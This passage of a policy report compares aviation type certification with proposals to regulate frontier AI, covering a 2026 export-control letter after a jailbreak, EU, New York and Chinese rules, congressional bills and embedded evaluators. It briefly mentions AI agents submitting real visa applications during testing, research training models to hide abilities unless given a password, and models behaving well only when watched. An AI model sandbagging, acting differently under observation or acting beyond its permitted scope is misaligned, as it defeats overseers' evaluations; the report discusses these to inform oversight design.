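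Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the license requirement. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the June 30 letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. This gave the department a say in one company's future releases, a power that no statute gives it over the industry.

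### A grounding without a certification basis

The letter had much the same effect as the FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX. Boeing's engineers could compare their aircraft with a written certification basis, but no regulation specified how well a model must resist jailbreaks, so Anthropic could not have checked its safeguards against the government's standard before release. The company thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible and argued that banning models with any narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

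After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale resembles the severity classes that determine aviation software levels, but those classes are part of a safety rule, and the aviation authority can reject a company's classification. The jailbreak scale is voluntary, so it doesn't require Commerce to follow it or give Commerce the power to enforce it.

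The legal basis for the letter was also weak. BIS can notify a company by private letter that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to control semiconductor sales to specific buyers in China, and often follows them with public rules. It describes the breadth of the Anthropic letter as unprecedented.

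Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems with the Commerce Department's letter. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but applied the letter to foreigners everywhere. It also had to treat a conversation with a model as an export, although Fable users receive only answers, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers. The essay rejects this argument because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover a program's compiled code, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

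Model weights would be easier to control. A Biden-era regulation would have put them on the export control list, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the regulation, and formally did so in a new rule in November 2026. That rule, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), mainly restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

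No court ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore still threaten to send another letter, though it doesn't know whether a judge would uphold it.

According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau can restrict their models if they ignore the June executive order. This threat gives the voluntary framework some force, much as the FAA's power over certificates gives force to DO-178C. But an applicant that follows DO-178C knows in detail what the FAA expects, and an applicant that doesn't can propose another method. A developer that follows the executive order gets no assurance that its model is acceptable.

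Kessler also said the letter needed no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, objected to case-by-case enforcement. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

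Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a particular reason to worry about unequal treatment in this case. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026), which expected the government to contest the ruling. The ruling did not concern the Commerce letter, and it doesn't show that Commerce acted out of hostility. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so it did not single out Anthropic entirely. Commerce could more easily rebut the suspicion of unequal treatment if it applied the same written requirements to every developer.

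### The Super Intelligence Force and New York

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate his administration's AI strategy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force has 120 days to send the president recommendations. They would be due around February 1, 2027, if the period began on October 4. The Hindustan Times reports that the force's draft topics include standards for advanced models and whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

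The force can't approve a model or order a company to withdraw one, but in practice its leader already gives instructions. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said the government "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organizations patch their systems. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", but the administration is building on a voluntary accord with the companies.

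New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

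Under the act, New York can therefore demand information and punish a company that withholds it, but it can't approve or refuse a release. The bill the legislature passed would also have forbidden developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature dropped that ban from the final version. The penalties are small for companies of this size, and the state issues no certificate that it could revoke.

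### Europe, Britain and China

Outside China, the European Commission has the broadest written powers over frontier AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

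Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can request that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

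The Act also has a close equivalent to aviation's means of compliance. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following an approved code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with comments from industry and others. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the code nor a recognized European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta declined to sign the code.

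An AI developer that proposes an unusual method can put its model on the European market while the Commission is still deciding whether to accept that method. An aircraft manufacturer that proposes a method EASA dislikes has no certificate until the two agree, and loses money every month. The Commission therefore has less leverage than EASA over a company that drags out the argument, and more need for staff who can find problems quickly. Its enforcement powers are also only a few months old.

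The UK's AI Security Institute has technical skill but no regulatory power. It tests models when developers give it access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safeguards. It can't compel a developer to submit a model or delay a release. Companies may cooperate more candidly with an institute that has no enforcement powers, but its access lasts only as long as they see some benefit in giving it.

China's rules come closest to approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government if their generative AI services are open to the public and can influence public opinion. In practice, a company registers its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Officials can inspect the service, demand information about its training data and order the company to suspend the service.

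The Chinese government can refuse to approve a model, but it uses this power largely to control content. Technical guidance issued in 2024 required companies to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. DO-178C has no such pass mark. Many of the questions concern political and other prohibited content, so a model could pass while being very good at writing cyberattacks. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

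| Body | Stop a release | Set requirements | Demand information | Punish | Judge the evidence itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, for airliners | Yes, by withholding the certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; delegates do much of the checking |
| US Commerce Department | It blocked foreign access in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds | None published for model safety | Through conditions it negotiated with Anthropic | Yes, for export violations | Relies on CAISI |
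| CAISI | No | Voluntary standards only | By agreement | No | Yes |
| NSA, under the June order | No | Only the threshold for a covered model | By agreement | No | Yes, for cyber capabilities |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | It recommends them to the president | No | No | No |
| New York State, from January 2027 | No | Disclosure and reporting rules | Yes | Fines | The act does not make it test models |
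| European Commission | It can request withdrawal, backed by fines | It can approve codes and assess alternatives | Yes | Fines | Yes, with outside experts if needed |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | By agreement | No | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, largely on content |

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) distinguishes creating a body that can evaluate models from giving the government legal authority to act on the results. The United States has CAISI for evaluation, and Commerce borrowed its authority from export law, but evaluation and authority don't work together in any settled way.

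### What Congress could add

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to supply the missing authority. Under some of them a developer would have to wait for the government, and under others the government would have to act to stop a model:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers found in a review | The developer may release after the deadline |
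| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The model lacks the department's approval | The model stays unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The model stays available |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of very large harm | The model stays available |
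| Senate draft | The government, in a form still under negotiation | The government judges the model unsafe | Undecided |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training and safety tests, before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without waiting if the government missed its deadline.

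That exception protects companies from delays at a slow or understaffed agency, which are a reasonable fear given how the FAA's workload grew. It also means that a shortage of reviewers would weaken the control. When the FAA lacks the staff to inspect an aircraft, the manufacturer waits, whereas under this bill the NSA could lose its say over a model because its experts were busy with another one. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can't replace the government here because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

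The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to a type certificate. Companies would need a new department's authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and its approval before deploying them. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, and some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. But the sponsors also want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary halt to some advanced development, so someone who wanted only the approval system would have to accept those measures too.

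Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and have a Commerce under secretary write rules for developers' safety frameworks (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The largest developers would also have to hire licensed private auditors. The emergency order could cover developing a model or using it inside the company, as well as releasing it (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). An airliner normally carries no passengers until it is certified, but an AI model can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as the visa applications showed.

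Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government stop a model only if it risked causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would be the only federal agency able to act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

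A judge would protect developers from another unexplained letter, and Anthropic has good reason to want that. Anthropic's draft would also reverse aviation's burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, whereas Commerce would have to show that a catastrophe was foreseeable and near. If a developer and the government both had weak evidence about a model, it would stay on the market under Anthropic's rule but not under aviation's. The jailbreak of June 2026 would probably not have met the draft's standard, if Anthropic's description of it is accurate.

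The least settled proposal comes from Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that the proposal would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

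None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will expire in early January and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act with stronger reporting and audit requirements, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes.

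The new version would override only weaker state laws, so New York could keep stricter rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws.

Even with these majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI development, and his task force will still be preparing its recommendations when the new Congress meets.

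## Whether an aviation-style authority could work for frontier AI

Congress could make it illegal to release a frontier AI model without an agency's approval, but the agency would need a basis for approving or refusing a model. The FAA has written requirements, accepted methods such as DO-178C, and engineers and delegates who can interpret the results, all built up over decades. The two AI proposals that borrow most from aviation are one from 2024, which maps type certification onto model development, and a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

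### Type certification for a model

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy that would approve a model twice, before training and before release. The process would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used when Salvador wrote.

| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator decides |
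|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Consults the regulator and reports how much computing it plans to use | Whether the project is large enough to need certification |
| Before training | Submits the design, training schedule, predicted capabilities, safety measures and security arrangements | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model and plans how it will show compliance | Whether training may continue, and which requirements apply |
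| Showing and finding compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether the company may release the model, and on what conditions |
| After release | Repeats tests and reports incidents | Whether to suspend or revoke approval |

The developer has to predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. Training takes months, and developers save intermediate versions, so the regulator can compare each version with the prediction. A developer that overestimates the model's abilities has to pay for safety measures it doesn't need, and one that underestimates them risks a pause. If a model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was still improving, the regulator could stop the run.

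Salvador wants approval this early partly because a trained model is a file that a thief could copy even if the developer never releases it. Data centers would therefore need certification too, with security that matches the model's expected capabilities. An aircraft manufacturer needs no such approval to start building a prototype.

While the model trains, the regulator and developer write the certification basis and a test plan. The regulator can add special conditions for new abilities. If saved versions suggest that the model will browse the internet on its own, for example, the regulator might require it to obey robots.txt files, which specify the pages of a website that automated visitors may access.

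After training, the developer runs the tests. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests without telling the developer which ones. A developer that fails a requirement can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval of a narrower release.

Salvador calls the FAA's process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the time he wrote. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad on the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. He also proposes that the regulator and its outside experts do most of the checking, whereas in aviation delegates do most of it. His scheme would therefore need more public staff per project than aviation certification does.

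He grades twelve practical problems as shallow, deep or blurry, using "blurry" where he thinks nobody can tell yet. He grades five as deep, including writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them.

### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He used to favor laws that only made developers disclose their safety practices and incidents, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules modeled on agencies like the FAA.

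Under his plan, a qualified third party would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The third party could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

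According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold, but only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research.

Amodei's proposal follows the aviation model less closely than Salvador's. The FAA must find that a design meets its requirements before it issues a certificate, whereas Amodei would require a test and let the government act on a bad result. He also wants safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism. Two days after he published the essay, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which offered no safeguards against either.

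Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that the plan went far beyond what Washington was seriously considering, and predicts that critics will accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. The size thresholds partly answer that charge by exempting small companies. But a growing rival would have to meet the rules just as it became a serious competitor, when the cost of compliance would matter more to it than to Anthropic.

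Congress could supply some of what an aviation-style authority needs, such as a point at which the law requires approval and the power to withdraw that approval, but legislation can't produce a reliable test.

### A point at which approval is needed

An airliner earns little until airlines can fly passengers in it, so its manufacturer has a strong reason to wait for certification. An AI company, by contrast, can use a model for its own research and software as soon as training ends. That internal use may also cause harm, as when Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications during testing. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) first defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. An approval rule that applied only at that point would come too late to prevent harm from internal use.

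Salvador's proposal to require approval before training is the most direct answer. Few data centers can train a frontier model, and a single run cost over $100 million when he wrote, so he thinks developers would struggle to hide one. But he considers secret internal use a deep problem, because a company could copy a model after a supervised training run and quietly use the copy.

His main defense is to protect and reward whistleblowers. Volkswagen put devices that cheated emissions tests in 11 million vehicles, and regulators learned of them when an employee defied his supervisors. But the Boeing employees acting for the FAA who knew about the slow simulator response apparently never told the agency.

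The FAA issues special airworthiness certificates for test flying, so a manufacturer can legally fly an unapproved aircraft within limits. An AI regulator could similarly license companies to use unapproved models internally, with limits on what the models may connect to and a duty to keep records. Companies would have less reason to hide internal use if it were legal, although a company in a hurry might still break the limits.

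The law would also have to specify which models need approval. Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows it in advance, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, and chips keep getting cheaper. Salvador cites a projection that training a model with the abilities implied by his threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Dangerous models will fall below the threshold if the regulator leaves it unchanged, but if the regulator lowers it, it may have to examine hundreds of small projects.

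Anthropic's size test would spare the agency that work by exempting small companies, even one whose model was as dangerous as a large company's. A law could let the agency adjust the threshold, but the agency would still need a better way to predict a model's danger before training.

### Power to withdraw approval

Withdrawing a model can be much easier than grounding an aircraft if the developer runs it on its own computers, because there is no hardware to recall and there are no mechanics to instruct. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after one letter. However, customers who had built products on the models lost access.

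Aviation-style enforcement does not work for open-weight models, whose files the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Once thousands of people have copies, an order to the developer has almost no effect, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

A regulator would therefore have to treat publication of the weights as irreversible and judge it more strictly. Salvador proposes matching the tests to the planned release, so a developer that wanted to publish its weights would have to test the model after deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards. The model would be safe to publish only if it lacked the dangerous ability or society could cope with everyone having that ability.

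This rule is workable, but it has significant drawbacks. Researchers and small companies rely on open models because they can study and adapt them without the developer's permission. Under a strict rule, the most capable models might never qualify. An authority can also do little about stolen weights, which is a good argument for including security in the approval.

### Acceptance across borders

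An aircraft has to enter a country's airspace to be useful there, so each country can insist on its own approval. But a hacker abroad can attack an American hospital using a model that no American agency has approved. A foreign developer can also publish a model's weights for Americans to download. National approval would therefore protect the public less for AI than for aircraft.

Salvador also rates the effect of delays on America's lead over rival countries as a deep problem, and he writes that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year. He notes that American drug reviews became faster as the regulator gained experience, and that the median fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But an 11-month review would use up nearly all of a year's lead.

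A developer that has to delay a model's public release still has the model, and the government could have it too if the law gave it access, so most of the military and scientific advantage would remain. The company would lose revenue, and its competitors would catch up in the market. Refusing to allow training would be a much greater sacrifice, because the model wouldn't exist.

Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate their rules and admit other countries as they meet the same standards. Each country would keep its own authority, much as the FAA and EASA do when they validate each other's certificates. The countries would have some common ground to build on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared state and international laws through June 2026 and found that four measures for developers appeared repeatedly.

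The more demanding American state bills failed, and the modest ones that became law mostly required what companies already did. Countries are therefore agreeing on duties that fall well short of requiring approval before release. China does review services before release, but mainly for prohibited content, so an American agency would learn little about cyberattack risks from a Chinese approval.

### A product fixed enough to certify

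The FAA approves a particular design, and the manufacturer must get approval for changes to it. A frontier model has no comparable final version. When Anthropic added a new safety classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026, it changed what the public could do with the model, possibly without changing the model itself.

A model's abilities can also grow without any change to the model. Someone may discover a better way to phrase requests, or write software that calls the model many times and keeps the best answer. An evaluation that was correct in March could therefore understate what people can do with the model in September.

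Aviation regulators certify design changes. Salvador proposes that AI developers tell the regulator when they plan to adjust a released model for safety, and repeat a sample of the tests if the change is significant. The model would normally stay available in the meantime. Once someone has written a software test, a developer can often repeat it in hours, while a flight test needs an aircraft, a crew and the right weather. A regulator could therefore require developers to repeat every automated test after each update, which would be impractical with an airliner's flight tests.

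Defining a major change by test scores would catch any change that affects those scores. Other changes would probably get through, as happened when Boeing made MCAS stronger without updating the safety assessment. An AI developer might similarly give a model access to a company's payment system and call the change minor because the model itself was the same. The regulator would have to define a major change by what the model can now affect as well as by its test scores.

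### Requirements and failure conditions

Aircraft requirements can be exact. Salvador quotes one that requires twin-engine airliners to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent at a certain point after takeoff. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. His example of a requirement for an AI model is a low rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias, which is measurable but doesn't address cyberattacks or biological weapons.

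Aviation's requirements are easier to write because each system has a job, and engineers can list the ways it might fail. In a September paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants what an AI system is for and what nobody should use it for. A company selling a runway-detection camera can answer in a paragraph, but one selling a model that writes software, drafts contracts and explains chemistry can't give a complete answer. Much of the danger also comes from the model doing what a malicious user asks, which its developer might not count as a failure.

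A regulator could instead start from the harm, as Amodei does to arrive at four risks. It could use the casualty and damage figures in Anthropic's draft bill much as the FAA uses its definition of a catastrophic failure.

The regulator would still have to work out how much the model contributed. If a model gives a hacker a working attack that he could have got from an older, freely available model, blocking the new model would achieve very little. Anthropic made this argument about the jailbreak in June.

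Salvador thinks the most threatening problem may be writing a complete set of requirements. Regulators might not foresee a new kind of harm, or might assume that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one. Risks that look manageable separately may also combine. He cites a related objection by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who argue that approval works best with large samples and well-defined risks, which AI lacks. For example, the FAA's rule for commercial space launches allows an expected 0.0001 casualties per launch, but nobody could calculate a comparable figure for a language model.

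DO-178C doesn't establish a failure rate for software either, but it has a long accident record behind it. If its objectives had been badly wrong, crashes would probably have exposed the problem. An AI regulator would have to write its requirements without such a record, and the accidents it most wants to prevent are too serious to wait for and learn from.

Amodei has doubts about fixed lists of requirements, based on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. He warns that unimportant requirements can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. This is a problem for regulation modeled on aviation, which has very long lists. The FAA can fill gaps with special conditions and can refuse an unsafe design that breaks no rule. An AI regulator would need both powers, and staff who notice risks missing from the list.

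### The means of compliance, and aviation's own trouble with AI

Even if the regulator wrote a good requirement, such as that a model must not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer would need an accepted way to show that its model complies. If testers get dangerous help from the model, it fails. If they don't, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Salvador also describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to hide its abilities unless it received a password. A dishonest developer could use the same method to pass a safety test, as Volkswagen used defeat devices to pass emissions tests.

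Developers could argue that weaker models were safe because they couldn't help with a dangerous task even when skilled testers tried hard to make them. Once a model can help with such a task, its developer has to show instead that the safeguards will hold against millions of users. This is closer to showing that a flight-control computer won't fail, and it needs much more evidence.

Aviation faces a simpler version of this problem. EASA can already refuse to certify an aircraft, and manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks such as assisting pilots. DO-178C is poorly suited to machine learning. A reviewer of conventional software can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and then to the tests. A neural network's behavior depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no particular group of them implements a requirement such as recognizing a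 runway in fog.

Coverage testing also loses much of its value. In the hypothetical airliner, four test cases checked each condition in the decision to lower the nose. A typical image-recognition network performs almost the same arithmetic on every picture, so testing it on one picture can run nearly all its code but reveal almost nothing about how it will handle the next one.

EASA says it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behavior fully through requirements, as engineers do for conventional systems. It also wants evidence of where the training data came from, who labeled it, and whether it represents the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. The company would have to show that the system copes with new inputs and unusual conditions, and monitor it in service. EASA has sponsored research into how to do this.

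EASA published its AI roadmap in May 2023 and expanded its guidance in March 2024 to cover systems that act under human oversight. On November 10, 2025, it published for comment a proposal containing detailed specifications and, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), acceptable means of compliance. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each field of aviation. EASA proposed a third edition of the guidance in June 2026. This phase of the work runs to 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

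SAE International, which publishes ARP4754A, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a development standard for machine-learned functions in aircraft.

More than three years after the roadmap, EASA was still consulting on how applicants could show that learned systems are safe, even though it had all the legal power it needed. Some of this time went into consultation and fitting the rules to the EU's AI Act, so technical difficulty doesn't account for all of it. But a runway detector has one job, a defined set of operating conditions and a pilot who can take over. If an accepted method takes years for that, one for a general-purpose model will probably be harder to write.

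AI regulators might have an easier task in one respect. Aviation regulators must judge whether an airliner's critical systems will almost never fail, whereas AI regulators could begin with coarser judgments, such as whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. Evaluators can test that directly on computers built for the purpose. They can't test as directly whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody should make one to check the model's instructions. Loss of control may be the hardest to test, because a model might behave well when it can tell it is being watched.

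### Officials who can judge the evidence

Government agencies have trouble hiring AI specialists. Salvador cites figures suggesting that about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9 percent of PhD holders generally. AI specialists in one survey ranked government jobs below university and industry jobs for colleagues, growth and freedom to pursue their research. Even the FAA's certification service, which has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, lacked people who understood MCAS.

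On the other hand, there are very few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five and suggests that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. At that scale, 200 good specialists would give the government 40 for each company. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for five airliner families. The government could charge developers fees to pay for the staff, as the American drug regulator does, though an agency that depends on those fees may become reluctant to upset the companies paying them. (Private evaluators and company employees could also do some of the work, which raises the questions of independence familiar from Boeing.)

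The institute also examined a framework that requires the government to evaluate models before release but doesn't let it block them. If the evaluators miss a deadline, developers may release the model anyway. The institute concluded that such a rule binds developers only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Staff and tools matter even more for an agency that can refuse approval, because an understaffed one would either delay every developer or approve models it hadn't properly examined.

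### What to do before the tests are good enough

EASA can wait for a good way to show that learned systems are safe, because manufacturers can use conventional software instead and passengers will hardly notice. Frontier models have no conventional substitute. Requiring developers to prove safety by a method that doesn't exist would amount to a ban, but if an AI regulator approved every model that passed the available tests, the public might trust the approval more than it deserved.

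There are still good reasons to create early the power to refuse approval. Developers would have a strong motive to invent better tests because they would need them to sell their products. The FAA had this power during the decade when DO-178 was still vague, and the problems on projects from that time helped engineers write a better document. An agency could also start where the tests are strongest, perhaps by requiring approval for cyber capabilities first while only collecting evidence on loss of control.

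Anthropic (2026) describes frontier AI evaluation as a "young" field and acknowledges more confidence in some parts of its framework than in others. That is a reason to keep detailed tests out of the statute, since Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. Aviation leaves its methods to voluntary documents, so RTCA and EUROCAE could revise DO-178B without an act of Congress. An AI law could likewise name the harms and grant an agency the power to refuse approval, then let the agency publish requirements and recognize methods as they improve.

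The agency would need some discretion to act on dangers that nobody had listed. But it should have to give its reasons in writing and let the developer respond. Otherwise, a refusal would look much like the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026.

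## Evaluators and auditors inside AI companies, and what the 737 MAX implies for them

An AI regulator with 200 specialists would still depend on people who know the developers' systems from the inside, much as the FAA depends on its delegates. Outsiders have begun to do some of this work. Six of them have desks at Anthropic, and six companies promised the White House in September 2026 to have independent audits. But none of these evaluators acts for a government. Anthropic can release a model even if an evaluator there rejects its safety analysis, whereas an aircraft lacks a finding it legally needs if a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA rejects one.

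### The embedded evaluators

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

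Anthropic announced the first team with this level of access on October 15. The team comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because METR's people may also work with its competitors, but says it generally tries to share those details when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the six apart from its other staff, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

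METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that only METR has reached the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but their work is subject to the same kind of redactions as METR's.

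These terms followed a dispute over how much control the companies would have. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. It does reserve the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports but redacts confidential information, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

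Access of this kind improves on what METR had before. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report from outside, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Outside reviewers mostly learn what the company chooses to show them or what they ask about, while an embedded team can also come across things it didn't know to ask for.

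### The White House accord and the state audit laws

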